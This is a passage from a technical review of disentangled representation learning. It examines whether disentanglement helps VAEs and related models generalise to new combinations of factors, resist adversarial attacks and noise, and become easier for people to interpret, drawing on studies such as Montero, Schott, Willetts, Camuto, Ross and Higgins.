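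The encoders gave the new images the wrong codes. On dSprites and Shapes3D, these codes overlapped with those of combinations in the training data. The errors in the codes were smaller on MPI3D. The reconstructions usually had the right position or colour but the wrong shape, such as an ellipse in place of a square.

Two further experiments confirmed that the encoder was at fault:

- Montero and colleagues trained encoders with labels to output the true factors, without any decoder. These encoders failed on the same combinations.
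- They trained a complete model on all the images, froze its decoder, and trained a new encoder on the incomplete data. The decoder could already draw every combination, but the new encoder still gave it the wrong codes.

Together with the earlier test of a decoder given the true factors, this means that the encoder and decoder can each fail independently.

In 2019 Nicholas Watters and colleagues trained a model with a spatial broadcast decoder, which gives each location in the picture the latents and that location's coordinates. The training pictures never showed a circle in the middle, and the model still encoded circles there correctly. Montero and colleagues reproduced this result. But the same kind of model failed when they trained it on triangles and squares and left only the squares out of the middle.

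Whether disentangled models handle new combinations of familiar factors may depend on how the factors combine in the image. In Shapes3D, the floor colour and the wall colour determine different pixels, so a model can learn each colour from its own area. When an object's shape and position both vary, they jointly determine the same pixels. A model can't identify a square from a fixed set of pixels, because the relevant pixels change as the square moves.

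To test this idea, Montero and colleagues removed certain pairings of floor and wall colours from Shapes3D, and cylinders and spheres on a salmon background from MPI3D. The models now encoded and reconstructed the missing combinations correctly. The MPI3D test involved shape, so shape is not always a problem. Continuous latents do not seem to explain the failures either, because CascadeVAE, which also has discrete latents, failed on squares in new positions too.

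### Seventeen approaches on the same splits

*Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain* (Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) reports a much larger test, with more than 2,000 models. The models came from 17 approaches: beta-VAE, three methods that learn from related images (Ada-GVAE, SlowVAE and PCL), ten supervised networks, and three networks pretrained on ordinary photographs. Each model predicted the factors from an image. For the four methods that learned without labels, a small neural network made the predictions from the frozen latents.

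About 30% of each dataset was available for training, and there were four ways to choose it:

- *Random* splits chose images at random.
- *Composition* splits left out combinations. On MPI3D, each training image had at least one of the two arm angles in the lowest six of its 40 positions, and the test images had both angles above that.
- *Interpolation* splits left out some values in the middle of each factor's range.
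- *Extrapolation* splits left out the highest values.

The score was R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always guessing the average, and negative for anything worse. The table gives R² × 100 on the MPI3D photographs. The pretrained DenseNet had the best composition score overall. Among the supervised networks trained from scratch, the best was the rotation-equivariant network, whose internal features rotate with the image.

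| Method | Random | Composition | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta-VAE | 79.4 | −6.2 | 10.9 | −9.9 |
| Ada-GVAE | 64.5 | −3.3 | 9.5 | −3.6 |
| SlowVAE | 89.0 | −16.6 | −10.9 | −31.5 |
| PCL | 95.8 | 10.7 | 21.8 | −4.1 |
| Rotation-equivariant network | 99.9 | 45.9 | 45.8 | 10.5 |
| DenseNet, pretrained | 44.0 | 49.0 | 72.2 | 38.9 |

Beta-VAE did worse on new combinations of arm angles than a constant guess would. The supervised networks did better but still lost more than half their score. The comparison favours the supervised networks because labels were used to train the whole network, not just the final predictions. The pretrained DenseNet's low score on the random split comes from runs with enormously different results.

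When Schott and colleagues gave the small prediction network the true factors as input, it scored at least 0.99 on every split. The weakness was therefore in the encoders, as in the 2022 study by Montero and colleagues.

On Shapes3D, by contrast, beta-VAE scored 99.6 on the composition split, which covered only the viewing angle and the colours of the floor, wall and object. Schott and colleagues point out that these colours appear in almost the same place in every picture, so a network can read them from fixed spots. This fits the explanation based on interacting factors. The MPI3D failure also supports that explanation, because it involved two arm angles rather than shape, and those angles jointly determine where the object appears.

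The dSprites results suggest that architecture can matter more than disentanglement. Schott and colleagues limited rotations to a quarter turn, so that each picture of a square had only one correct answer. Beta-VAE then scored 4.3 on new combinations of rotation and position, while CoordConv, a supervised network that also receives each pixel's coordinates, scored 99.1. But CoordConv scored only 27.7 on the MPI3D photographs, so adding coordinates does not work well on every dataset.

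The models did show some separation between factors. When a single factor took a value outside the training range, they usually still predicted the other factors accurately, but their predictions of the unfamiliar factor moved towards its average in the training data.

### Familiar shapes at familiar sizes

Mahon and colleagues tested new combinations of shape and size. They removed all images with one pair of values, trained a model on the rest, and then trained a small neural network to predict shape and size from the model's codes. They repeated this for five to eight pairs per dataset. The table gives beta-VAE's accuracy in per cent, adjusted so that guessing scores 0. "Random" means the test images were a random sample, so their combinations were familiar.

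| Dataset | Shape, random | Shape, new pair | Size, random | Size, new pair | Both right, new pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 82 | 0 | 66 | 62 | 0 |
| Shapes3D | 96 | 33 | 97 | 68 | 15 |
| MPI3D | 91 | 89 | 77 | 4 | 2 |

On dSprites, predictions of size remained good while predictions of shape became much worse, and on MPI3D the reverse happened. This resembles the substitutions that Montero and colleagues found, in which a model keeps one factor and changes the other to reach a familiar combination. Even MTD, which is trained with labels for every factor, scored 0 for predicting both shape and size correctly on new pairs, although it scored at least 95 for each on random images. The highest score for predicting both was 30, from a partly supervised VAE on Shapes3D.

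The small prediction network could have caused some of the failures by learning that a certain size never goes with a certain shape. Mahon and colleagues consider this unlikely because a linear classifier, which they argue could not learn such a rule, did even worse. But this check is weak, because the linear classifier was also much less accurate on familiar combinations.

Mahon and colleagues, unlike Montero and colleagues, conclude that the degree of disentanglement matters. Across their models and datasets, accuracy on new pairs correlated with DCI disentanglement (0.46), MIG (0.57) and their own single-neuron score (0.85). Schott and colleagues also found a positive correlation (0.63) between DCI disentanglement and R². Mahon and colleagues object that earlier studies judged only the decoder's images, but Montero and colleagues' 2022 study examined the latent codes.

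The findings are compatible if disentanglement helps a little where some success is possible, as on Shapes3D, but is not enough to solve the harder cases. Most of Mahon and colleagues' joint scores on dSprites and MPI3D were at or near zero, so the correlation provides little evidence about those datasets.

### Why exact coordinates are not enough

A decoder can fail on new combinations even when it is given perfect factors, which is surprising because it only has to draw what the factors specify. *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents* (Liang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) studied this in a deliberately simple setting. The decoder receives the coordinates x and y and has to draw one soft spot at that position in an N-by-N picture. The training data included every value of x and every value of y, but no spots in a square region at the centre or in a corner.

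The decoder failed inside the missing region, whichever way Liang and colleagues encoded the coordinates. It usually drew several spots at once. These lined up with the correct row or column but lay at positions from the training data. If D is the decoder, its output for a new pair was approximately

$$D(x,y)\approx D(x,\bar y)+D(\bar x,y)$$

where x̄ and ȳ stand for averages of the training inputs. The decoder had memorised whole pictures, and for a new position it superposed pictures that shared the x coordinate with pictures that shared the y coordinate. Measurements inside the network showed x and y becoming more mixed from layer to layer. Separate inputs therefore do not ensure that the rest of the network keeps the factors separate.

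A better solution exists because a round Gaussian spot is the product of two stripes. If i and j are a pixel's coordinates and s is the width of the spot, then

$$e^{-[(i-x)^2+(j-y)^2]/2s^2}=e^{-(i-x)^2/2s^2}\times e^{-(j-y)^2/2s^2}$$

The first factor on the right is a vertical stripe at x, and the second is a horizontal stripe at y. A network that can draw each stripe separately only has to keep the area where they cross, and this works for any pair of coordinates.

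Liang and colleagues found two ways to make the decoder learn this. One was an architecture that converts each coordinate into its own N-by-N pattern before combining the patterns. Penalties favour simple patterns, such as stripes, over memorising every position separately. These penalties were essential because without them the network had the lowest error on training positions and the highest on new ones.

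The other way was to add pictures of single stripes to the training data. A network trained only on stripes drew a cross at new positions, but after training on some spots as well, it drew proper spots. To place 90% of spots correctly, networks trained only on spots needed a number of pictures that grew roughly as N³, while networks trained on both needed about 2N stripes and 7N spots. Doubling the width of the picture therefore requires about eight times as much data when training on spots alone, but about twice as much when stripes are included.

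Both solutions require a picture of each factor on its own. This is easy to make for a coordinate, but it is not obvious what a picture of "square" without a size or position would look like. Liang and colleagues call the task a toy and do not claim their solutions apply everywhere.

### Larger codes

Some methods generalise better, but each adds something besides disentanglement. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Vector-based Representation is the Key*, replaced the single number for each factor with a vector, which can hold more information. They trained models on 10% of the images, then used 500 labelled examples to fit a linear classifier and tested it on the other 90%. The table gives results for Shapes3D.

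| Model | Accuracy, single numbers | Accuracy, vectors | DCI, single numbers | DCI, vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactorVAE | 0.39 | 0.96 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| Beta-TCVAE | 0.47 | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.31 |

Accuracy more than doubled in both cases, although beta-TCVAE became much less disentangled, so the improvement seems to come mainly from the larger code. In a comparison of code sizes, an ordinary autoencoder also improved as its code grew. The pressure to disentangle lowered classification accuracy but helped with predicting numerical values. Copying each number in the code several times did not raise the scores, so the extra dimensions have to add information to help.

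This test is also much easier than removing a range. A random 10% of Shapes3D is 48,000 images, and each of the 40 pairings of object colour and shape appears in about 1,200 of them. Each test image is a new combination of all six factors, but every pair of values in it appears in the training images. Yang and colleagues do not show that vectors would help a model draw squares where it had never trained on squares.

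### Decoders that add separate parts

An additive decoder draws a separate image from each latent, or group of latents, and adds the images together:

$$g(z_1,z_2)=g_1(z_1)+g_2(z_2)$$

*Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation* (2023) proves that, under certain assumptions, such a model can identify the latents and also draw combinations that were missing from training. The second part is easy to verify once the model has the right latents. Let a and a′ be two values of the first latent, and b and b′ two values of the second. Then

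$$g(a,b')=g(a,b)+g(a',b')-g(a',b)$$

If the learned decoder is also additive and draws the three combinations on the right correctly, it must draw the fourth correctly too. The paper confirms experimentally that additivity is crucial, and concludes that a decoder must be restricted in some way to generalise like this.

Additivity suits factors that affect separate parts of a picture, such as two objects that do not overlap. It fails for colour and shape, because adding a red circle to a blue square and subtracting a blue circle leaves a round red area, not a red square. Additive decoders therefore provide a guarantee mainly for factors that do not interact, and Montero and colleagues found that ordinary models could already succeed on factors of this kind.

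### Binding values to names

Civelekoğlu and Prémont-Schwarz (2026), in *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization*, address interacting factors by building the operation of swapping one property into the network. Like the holographic code of Velasquez Olivera and colleagues, theirs is a sum of pairs, each of which binds a name, here called a role, to a value:

$$O=\sum_j r_j\otimes f_j$$

Here ⊗ multiplies every entry of the role vector r_j by every entry of the value vector f_j, so O is a tensor-product representation (TPR). The holographic code instead compresses each pair into a single vector with the same number of entries. The TPR's role vectors are perpendicular and have length 1, so multiplying O by the vector for "colour" returns only the value for colour. The network can then replace that value with the one from another object.

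Civelekoğlu and Prémont-Schwarz used a version of the composition task from Montero and colleagues. They removed red squares from training in one test, squares on the right in another, and large shapes on the right in a third. TPR-Attention had a lower error on the missing combinations than an ordinary attention layer or a standard residual network. It also did better when they added a component that depended on two factors at once.

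The added condition is strong, because the network receives the true factors already sorted by role. It outputs another list of factors rather than a picture, so it never has to recognise or draw a square in a new position. The extra component is a simple formula, whereas shape and position interact in a much more complicated way in a picture. The experiments used only one layer, and Civelekoğlu and Prémont-Schwarz acknowledge that the advantage might not last in deeper networks.

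*Independent Density Estimation* (2025) has a similar limitation. It matches descriptions such as "red metal ball" to lists of an object's properties. It reports better results than a comparable network on six descriptions left out of training, but the property lists were fully disentangled from the start.

### Evidence from larger models

Representing factors separately may be necessary for reliable generalisation, though it is not sufficient. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) argues that a model can perfectly identify concepts in combinations absent from training only if its code is a sum of separate parts, such as one vector for "red" plus another for "square". It also describes a 2024 study of CLIP models, which learn to match images with text, where models with higher scores on measures such as DCI were more accurate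 on unfamiliar pairings of objects and attributes. This is a correlation, and the models may differ in other ways, but it extends the pattern beyond small VAEs.

*Disentanglement-Based Equivariant Learning for Compositional VQA* (2026) applies disentanglement to answering questions about images. Its method, DEAL, separates concepts and trains the representation to change in step with the input, a property called equivariance. DEAL beat the previous best method by 1.5% on CLEVR-CoGenT, where cubes and cylinders swap colours between training and testing, and by 2.4% on GQA-SGL, which tests new combinations in the wording of questions. Both gains are small, and they come from disentanglement and equivariance together.

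## Does disentanglement make models more robust to attack and corruption?

Training methods meant to disentangle factors often make VAEs harder to attack and less affected by noise, but the separation of factors is probably not the reason. The same methods also add noise to the latent code and make the encoder less sensitive to changes in its input, and added noise alone gives similar protection. Few experiments have varied disentanglement while holding the noise and the encoder's sensitivity fixed.

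### Three meanings of "robust"

Papers on disentanglement use the word for at least three properties:

- *Adversarial robustness* means that the output changes little when an attacker makes a small change to the input, chosen to do as much harm as possible.
- *Robustness to corruption* means that the output changes little under noise, blur, fog and other damage that nobody designed to fool the model.
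- *Insensitivity to other factors* means that a latent stays the same when factors other than its own change, which is what the Interventional Robustness Score (IRS) measures.

A latent can be insensitive to other factors while its encoder is easy to attack, because the IRS uses only undamaged images from the dataset. Suppose that the corner pixel is always black (0) in a set of pictures, and that an encoder computes one latent as

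$$z = x + 100\times(\text{corner pixel})$$

where x is an object's horizontal position, from −1 to 1. On every picture in the set, the latent equals x and no other factor affects it, so its score is a perfect 1. But raising the corner pixel to 0.02, which few people would notice, raises the latent by 2. That is enough to move the object from the left edge to the right edge. Random noise in the corner pixel would do similar damage. A trained encoder is unlikely to rely so heavily on one pixel, but small effects from thousands of pixels can add up in the same way.

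### How to attack a VAE

The usual attack makes a VAE redraw one image as another. The attacker takes an image x and a target image x_t, such as another person's face, and searches for a small change d that minimises

$$D_{KL}\big(q(z|x+d)\,\|\,q(z|x_t)\big)+\lambda\|d\|$$

The first term brings the altered image's code close to the target's, and the second keeps the change small. If the search succeeds, the altered image still looks like the original, but the decoder reconstructs it as the target. Other attacks work on the decoder's output directly, or have no target and are meant only to spoil the reconstruction.

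Willetts, Camuto and colleagues (2019), in *Improving VAEs' Robustness to Adversarial Attack*, give two reasons why adversarial attacks on VAEs work: a small change to the image can move the code a long way, and a small change to the code can greatly alter the output. With almost no noise in the code, a VAE can behave like a lookup table in which neighbouring codes belong to unrelated images. More noise counters this because the decoder receives a slightly different code each time it reconstructs an image, so neighbouring codes have to produce similar images.

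### Penalising total correlation

Willetts and colleagues tested whether beta-TCVAE's penalty on total correlation protects against these attacks. On dSprites, chairs and rendered faces, the attacker's final loss was much higher for penalised models than for a plain VAE, which means the attacks ended further from their targets. The loss often fell again when the penalty was very strong. The penalised models were also better at recovering the original chair images after the experimenters added random noise.

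A model with blurred output might seem robust only because it reconstructs every target poorly. Willetts and colleagues checked this and found that, as the penalty rose, the attacked output moved away from the target faster than the model's ordinary reconstruction of the target got worse. Blur therefore did not fully explain the apparent robustness. The difference was much less clear for attacks on the decoder's output.

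Beta-TCVAE gave only partial protection and still lost detail, so they also built Seatbelt-VAE, which has several layers of latents. Its decoder uses all the layers, and training penalises total correlation in the top one. In an earlier design, the decoder used only the bottom layer and the penalty did not help. They suggest this was because an attacker had to change only that layer.

With the strongest penalties on chairs and faces, the attacker's loss against Seatbelt-VAE grew by a factor of about ten million. That figure exaggerates the visible benefit, since the KL divergence between two codes can become enormous just because the encoder's noise is small. The negative log-probability of the target image, which depends on the decoder's output, only doubled.

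Accuracy on a later task is easier to interpret. The table shows how well a small neural network classified images from their latents, before and after an attack on the VAE. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and CIFAR-10 contains small photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle.

| Images | Plain VAE | Beta-TCVAE | Seatbelt-VAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 72% → 15% | 69% → 46% | 78% → 57% |
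| CIFAR-10 | 57% → 16% | 49% → 26% | 48% → 39% |

Both defences helped considerably, although on CIFAR-10 they lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 8 or 9 percentage points.

The attacks on the VAEs were adapted to the defence. Each search used the encoder under attack, and the attacks on Seatbelt-VAE targeted all its layers at once, which generally worked slightly better than targeting only the top or bottom layer. The classification test was less demanding because the attacker tried to match the code of an image from another class without using the classifier. An attacker who used the classifier might lower the accuracy further.

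Willetts and colleagues write that these gains are "not generally due to any noticeable improvements in disentanglement itself". They compared MIG with the attacker's loss across beta-TCVAE models and found no simple relationship.

### Noise and smoothness

The same five researchers then developed a theory of what protects a VAE. Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the Robustness of Variational Autoencoders*, start from the picture that the decoder draws from an image's mean code. They call the VAE r-robust to a change in the image if its output is more likely than not to stay within a distance r of that picture. The margin R is the size of change that the VAE can withstand in any direction before this fails. For small changes, they proved that approximately

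$$R\;\ge\;\frac{\sigma_{\min}\,\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\|J\|}$$

Here σ_min is the smallest noise level of any latent, ‖J‖ measures how quickly the encoder's means change as the pixels change, and p is the probability that the output stays within r without an attack. Φ⁻¹ converts p to the matching value of a standard normal variable. The guaranteed margin is therefore large when the encoder is noisy and smooth. The decoder affects the margin through p, because large errors are more likely when the decoder's output changes sharply with noise.

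If σ_min is 0.1, ‖J‖ is 0.5 and p is 0.84, then Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1 and the guaranteed margin is 0.2. Doubling the noise doubles the margin as long as p stays the same. But if the decoder reconstructs the image less reliably with the extra noise and p falls to 0.69, the margin is back to 0.2, and at p = 0.5 the guarantee disappears.

A larger β affects both the noise and the smoothness. Camuto and colleagues showed that the ideal encoder for beta-VAE satisfies

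$$q(z|x)\propto p(z)\,p(x|z)^{1/\beta}$$

As β increases, the image has less influence on the code, whose distribution widens towards the prior. With a linear decoder, for example, if a latent's noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 at β = 1, raising β to 10 would increase it to about 0.30. In experiments on MNIST, a larger β made the encoder noisier and smoother, and the measured margin grew.

The bound does not depend on whether the latents separate the factors. If one latent encodes a disc's size and another its brightness, with the same amount of noise in each, rotating them by 45 degrees mixes the two factors. But if the decoder undoes the rotation, the noise, ‖J‖ and the reconstructions stay the same, and so does the guaranteed margin.

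Camuto and colleagues also tested noise by itself, by training VAEs on MNIST with 0, 0.1, 0.5 or 1 added to the standard deviation of every latent's noise. Models with more noise had larger margins and recovered the original digits better after both attacks and random noise. This is good evidence that noise can provide the protection without a penalty designed for disentanglement. But the experiment cannot rule out a contribution from disentanglement, because Camuto and colleagues did not measure it in these models, and independent noise can itself push a VAE towards separate factors.

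*Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders* (2021) fixed the encoder's noise in advance and found that robustness depended mainly on the Lipschitz constants of the encoder and decoder, and less on the amount of noise. A network's Lipschitz constant limits how fast its output can change as its input changes, so a low constant makes the network smooth. Neither smoothness nor noise requires the model to separate factors.

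### Where the protection fails

A VAE with a larger margin can still be vulnerable to attack. In *Diagnosing Vulnerability of Variational Auto-Encoders to Adversarial Attacks*, Kuzina, Welling and Tomczak (2021) attacked beta-VAEs trained on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images. With a larger β, the attacks changed the code less, as measured by KL divergence. Part of this reduction occurs because extra noise lowers the divergence even when the code moves just as far. The altered images still looked like the originals, but the models reconstructed them as something closer to the attack's target.

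Kuzina and colleagues also attacked NVAE, a deep VAE with many layers of latents, using photographs from CelebA. They altered each photograph to match a target's code in only the top two layers. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the altered photographs scored 0.97 against the originals, but their reconstructions scored 0.65 against the target's reconstruction and only 0.25 against the original's. Having many layers is therefore not enough to prevent such attacks, though Seatbelt-VAE might still resist this one because it adds a penalty on total correlation that NVAE lacks.

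The penalty can even make a model less robust if the attacker can change the code itself, as could happen when one device encodes an image and sends the code to another for decoding. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Generative Autoencoders in the Latent Space*, Lu and Chen (2023) searched for small changes to the code that would damage the decoded image most. A larger weight on total correlation made beta-TCVAE less robust to these changes. Autoencoders without encoder noise were also more robust than VAEs, whereas noise had helped against attacks on the image.

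One study, *Measuring the Effect of Causal Disentanglement on the Adversarial Robustness* (2023), does report a strong link between separating features and robustness. It examined classifiers that divide their internal features into a causal part, meant to determine the class, and a confounder part, meant to hold misleading associations. Models in which the two parts were less correlated resisted seven attacks better (r = 0.82). The paper presents this as strong evidence that causal disentanglement helps.

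The evidence is too weak to support that conclusion. The models differed in other ways, this was the strongest correlation among five measurements, and the reported p-value of 0.001 implies only about a dozen data points. The result is also little evidence about codes like those of beta-VAE, because dividing features into two blocks is a much weaker requirement than giving every factor its own latent.

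### Training images from a disentangled generator

Disentanglement might also help a classifier indirectly, by supplying better training images. Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Robustness in the Wild via Adversarial Mixing with Disentangled Representations*, did this with StyleGAN. The generator's coarse layers control properties such as a face's pose, and its fine layers mainly control colour. Their method, AdvMix, assumes that the fine layers do not affect the label. It has four steps:

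1. Find the StyleGAN latents that best reproduce a training image.
2. Keep the latents for the coarse layers and replace those for the fine layers with random ones.
3. Adjust the new fine latents to make the current classifier give a wrong answer, starting from up to five random choices.
4. Train the classifier on the resulting image with the original label.

On CelebA, AdvMix raised the accuracy of a smile detector from 90.2% to 92.3%, which removed 21% of its errors. With random fine latents and without step 3, accuracy reached only 90.4%. AdvMix also improved detection of three other attributes by 1.1 to 2.1 percentage points.

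The search in step 3 matters most when some variations are rare. In one test, each digit had its own typical colour in the training images but a random colour in the test images. When 99.9% of the digits used to train StyleGAN were red, a linear classifier reached 53.6% accuracy with random replacement and 85.0% with AdvMix. When the colours were balanced, random replacement did slightly better, at 88.6% against 85.1%.

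All these accuracies are for ordinary test images, so they are evidence that AdvMix makes a classifier rely less on misleading cues such as colour, but not that it resists an attacker. Gowal and colleagues also did not compare StyleGAN with a less disentangled generator, so the contribution of disentanglement is unknown. Their method needs only a division between coarse and fine properties, but someone has to know that the fine ones are irrelevant to the task, which they would not be for a classifier of hair colour.

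### Filter-VAE

Zong, Wang and colleagues (2026) make a more direct claim in *Weakly-Supervised Disentangled Representation Learning via Filter-Based Adaptive Swapping*. Their model, Filter-VAE, learns partly from pairs of images that differ in one factor. It swaps the latents that seem to be shared within a pair and trains the decoder to reproduce both images despite the swap. In the robustness tests, a classifier identified traffic signs from only three latents, intended to represent shape, colour and orientation.

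Zong and colleagues compared Filter-VAE with three defences for image classifiers, FSR and two versions of KEMLP. The 17 tests were 15 kinds of corruption, a sticker placed on the sign, and an attack that could change each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range. On 8,000 synthetic images, Filter-VAE was the most accurate in 13 tests. The table shows five of the tests.

| Test | Best of the other methods | Filter-VAE |
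|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 60% | 91% |
| Gaussian noise | 73% | 77% |
| Changed contrast | 58% | 19% |
| Sticker | 51% | 57% |
| Pixel attack | 61% | 81% |

Filter-VAE's advantage was smaller on a more realistic set of 1,960 images. The researchers call these real-world images, although they generated them with a Google image model. Filter-VAE did best in eight of the 17 tests on this set. Under the pixel attack it scored 90.7%, while two other methods scored 92.7%.

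It is unclear how well the attacks were adapted to Filter-VAE. The sticker's pattern came from earlier work on other classifiers, though Zong and colleagues searched for the most damaging place to put it. They do not state which model they computed the pixel attack on. An attack computed on one network often fails against another, so a high score is much weaker evidence of robustness if they did not use Filter-VAE's own encoder and classifier.

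The paper attributes the robustness to the disentangled latents because different classifiers did well with them. But they all used the same encoder, so the comparison cannot show what disentanglement contributed. The choice of classifier also mattered. Under the pixel attack, a linear classifier reached 63% accuracy and a small neural network reached 82%.

Removing both filters that choose which latents to swap lowered DCI disentanglement from 0.49 to 0.45, but Zong and colleagues did not repeat the robustness tests on this version. Filter-VAE holds its KL term near a target of 11 nats on the traffic signs, which limits how much detail the code can carry. This could itself explain some of the resistance to noise and blur. The right comparison would be a VAE with the same KL term and classifier but mixed factors.

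## Does disentanglement make models easier to interpret?

Disentanglement makes small generative models easier for people to control and describe. The clearest evidence comes from codes that separate the factors perfectly or that use labels in training. People often disagree about what to call latents learned without labels, and even a latent with an obvious name may not explain how another model makes a decision. Researchers who study large language models mostly use sparse autoencoders instead, which have some of the same problems.

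### What an interpretable latent should make possible

Disentangled representations were supposed to let a person read an image's code and edit the image by changing one number. This claim can be tested in three ways. People who examine the same latent variable independently should give it the same name. They should be able to predict the effect of changing it well enough to get the result they want. The variable should also help explain a decision, such as why a classifier rejected a picture.

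A latent can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, everyone may agree that a latent encodes brightness even if the classifier ignores brightness.

### What latent traversals leave out

The usual evidence that a latent is interpretable is a latent traversal. But each traversal starts from one image, and changing the latent in the same way may affect other images differently.

Researchers also choose which traversals to publish. With ten latents, twenty starting images and five training runs, they have 1,000 rows to choose from. The published InfoGAN traversals of faces and chairs were the best of five runs. *DOT-VAE* (2022) describes its traversals of celebrity faces as "exemplar latents that encoded factors of variation" and says that some other latents went unused. Readers can't tell from these selections how many latents have no clear meaning.

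Naming a latent after looking at its traversal is also a weak test. If hair grows longer along a row of images while the face grows younger, an author can call the latent "hair length" and overlook the change in age. In *Exploring the Latent Space of Autoencoders with Interventional Assays*, Leeb, Bauer and colleagues (2021) deliberately changed latents to measure how they affect one another. They warn that the standard disentanglement scores may rely on spurious correlations because they ignore how the decoder generates images.

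A traversal also doesn't show how a separate classifier makes decisions. *Shortcut Detection with Variational Autoencoders* (2023) trains a beta-VAE on a labelled dataset, finds the latents that best predict the label, and shows their traversals to a human judge. In photographs of good and bad lemons, one of these latents controlled the camera's zoom. This is useful to know because a classifier could learn to judge lemons by the zoom, but it doesn't prove that any particular classifier does.

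Testing whether a classifier uses a particular feature requires intervening on the classifier itself. *Causal Learning and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks via Autoencoded Activations* (2018) trained autoencoders on a classifier's internal activations instead of on images. Researchers can then set one encoded feature to zero, pass the decoded activations back through the classifier, and see whether its output changes.

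### Matching a picture with sliders

Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, tested whether people could use latents to get a result they wanted. Each participant received two pictures from the same model and a slider for each latent of the first. They had to move the sliders until the first picture matched the second, with at least 90% agreement. They could skip a picture after 30 seconds without success.

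The two datasets were dSprites and Sinelines. Each Sinelines graph is the sum of a straight line and a sine wave, and is defined by five factors: the line's slope and height, and the wave's amplitude, frequency and phase. For each dataset, 15 people recruited online tried three models with five latents each: an ordinary autoencoder, a VAE, and a decoder controlled directly by the true factors.

| Dataset | Model | DCI disentanglement | MIG | Pictures matched |
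|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | Autoencoder | 0.14 | 0.03 | 15% |
| dSprites | VAE | 0.40 | 0.09 | 51% |
| dSprites | True factors | 1.00 | 1.00 | 75% |
| Sinelines | Autoencoder | 0.21 | 0.03 | 34% |
| Sinelines | VAE | 0.40 | 0.15 | 63% |
| Sinelines | True factors | 1.00 | 1.00 | 83% |

DCI and MIG both ranked the models in the same order as human success did. The difference between the autoencoder and the true factors was large and statistically clear, but the VAE's differences from the other two were only marginal. Because the study compared three very different models per dataset, it can't show whether a small improvement in DCI or MIG would help anyone.

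The scores also did not reflect how easy the VAEs were to use. Both had a DCI of 0.40, but participants found the dSprites VAE almost as hard to use as the autoencoder and the Sinelines VAE almost as easy as the true factors. Comments from a small pilot study suggest why. A participant quickly recognised that the Sinelines VAE had one latent for slope and another for height. Two latents of the dSprites VAE moved the shape diagonally, which confused the participant who used it.

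Ross and colleagues also tested participants with static images. Participants guessed whether one of an image's latents was low, medium or high, using either traversals or groups of example images. This task did not clearly distinguish the models. On Sinelines, participants who saw example images even did better with the autoencoder (81% correct) than with the true factors (65%).

Participants could often answer by finding a similar picture, without working out what the latent meant, so success with traversals does not prove that people understand the latent. A good latent can also have an unhelpful traversal, because some true factors were hard to judge from pictures. For example, a phase near zero looks almost the same as one near a full cycle, and changing a wave's frequency has no visible effect when its amplitude is close to zero.

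### Handwritten digits

Ross and colleagues then used the slider task on MNIST digits, which have no recorded factors beyond the digit itself. They lowered the required agreement to 75% and gave each model to 15 people. With five continuous latents, or the equivalent, the average success rates were:

| Model | Pictures matched |
|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 38% |
| VAE | 40% |
| InfoGAN | 51% |
| Beta-TCVAE | 62% |
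| Beta-TCVAE trained with digit labels | 73% |

Supporters of disentanglement would expect this order, and Ross and colleagues conclude that methods that improve disentanglement on synthetic data also make models of real data more interpretable. Their evidence is good for the model trained with labels, whose users could directly select the digit they wanted. It is weaker for the unsupervised methods, because the differences between those methods were small compared with the variation between participants.

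The study excluded anyone who did not match any MNIST pictures, which probably made the difficult models look better than they were. For the versions with ten latents, 88% of participants qualified with the labelled model but only 42% with the autoencoder.

Ten students also did the task while thinking aloud and naming the latents. All could name at least one latent of each beta-TCVAE, but only 20% could name any latent of the autoencoder. With the labelled model, their names for one latent included "Rotation", "rotate" and "LR Skew". Their names for one unsupervised beta-TCVAE latent were "thickness", "0-1", "closedness" and "2-0", which suggests this latent mixed the digit's style with its identity. When students understood the latents, they knew which slider to move and in which direction. Otherwise they tended to move sliders one at a time and watch the agreement figure.

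These models had at most ten continuous latents. Ross and colleagues expect that a hundred would overwhelm people unless only a few matter at a time.

### Naming faces and matching neurons

In *Unsupervised deep learning identifies semantic disentanglement in single inferotemporal face patch neurons*, Higgins, Chang and colleagues (2021) tested whether people agree on names for latents. They showed 300 people traversals of 11 latents learned by beta-VAE from faces, and asked them to choose from 16 properties, such as age and smiling, or "none of the above". On average, 32.1% chose the most popular answer for a latent, compared with 11.8% expected by chance. Agreement ranged from 10.9% to 70.5% across latents.

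The latents therefore had some shared meaning, but for a typical latent about two thirds of people rejected the most popular name. Some disagreements were minor, such as "eye distance" versus "eye size". Others, such as "gender" versus "hair length", would matter in an explanation. *Disentangled deep generative models reveal coding principles* (Soulos and Isik, 2024) reports that human raters could interpret most latents in another disentangled model of faces. Those latents also predicted human brain activity well.

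In their 2021 study, Higgins and colleagues mainly wanted to compare latents with single neurons. They used existing recordings of 159 neurons from a face-processing area in two macaques, made while the animals looked at 2,100 faces. For each neuron, they fitted a linear model to predict its response from the latents. Their alignment score is high when one latent has nearly all the weight in this prediction, much like DCI completeness with neurons in place of factors.

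Beta-VAE had a higher alignment score than every alternative, including a plain VAE, classifiers trained to recognise faces, and a face model built partly by hand. It scored about as high as randomly chosen groups of real neurons. When the researchers replaced the recordings with random mixtures of them, the scores dropped sharply, so the latents matched individual neurons better than combinations of neurons. Across 400 beta-VAEs, alignment also correlated strongly (r = 0.96) with Unsupervised Disentanglement Ranking (UDR), the score based on agreement between training runs.

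In another test, the researchers predicted each latent from its best-matching neuron, then gave the predictions to the decoder. With beta-VAE, 12 neurons were enough to produce recognisable reconstructions of faces that the model had not trained on. The plain VAE needed 27 neurons for reconstructions of similar quality.

This result has several limits:

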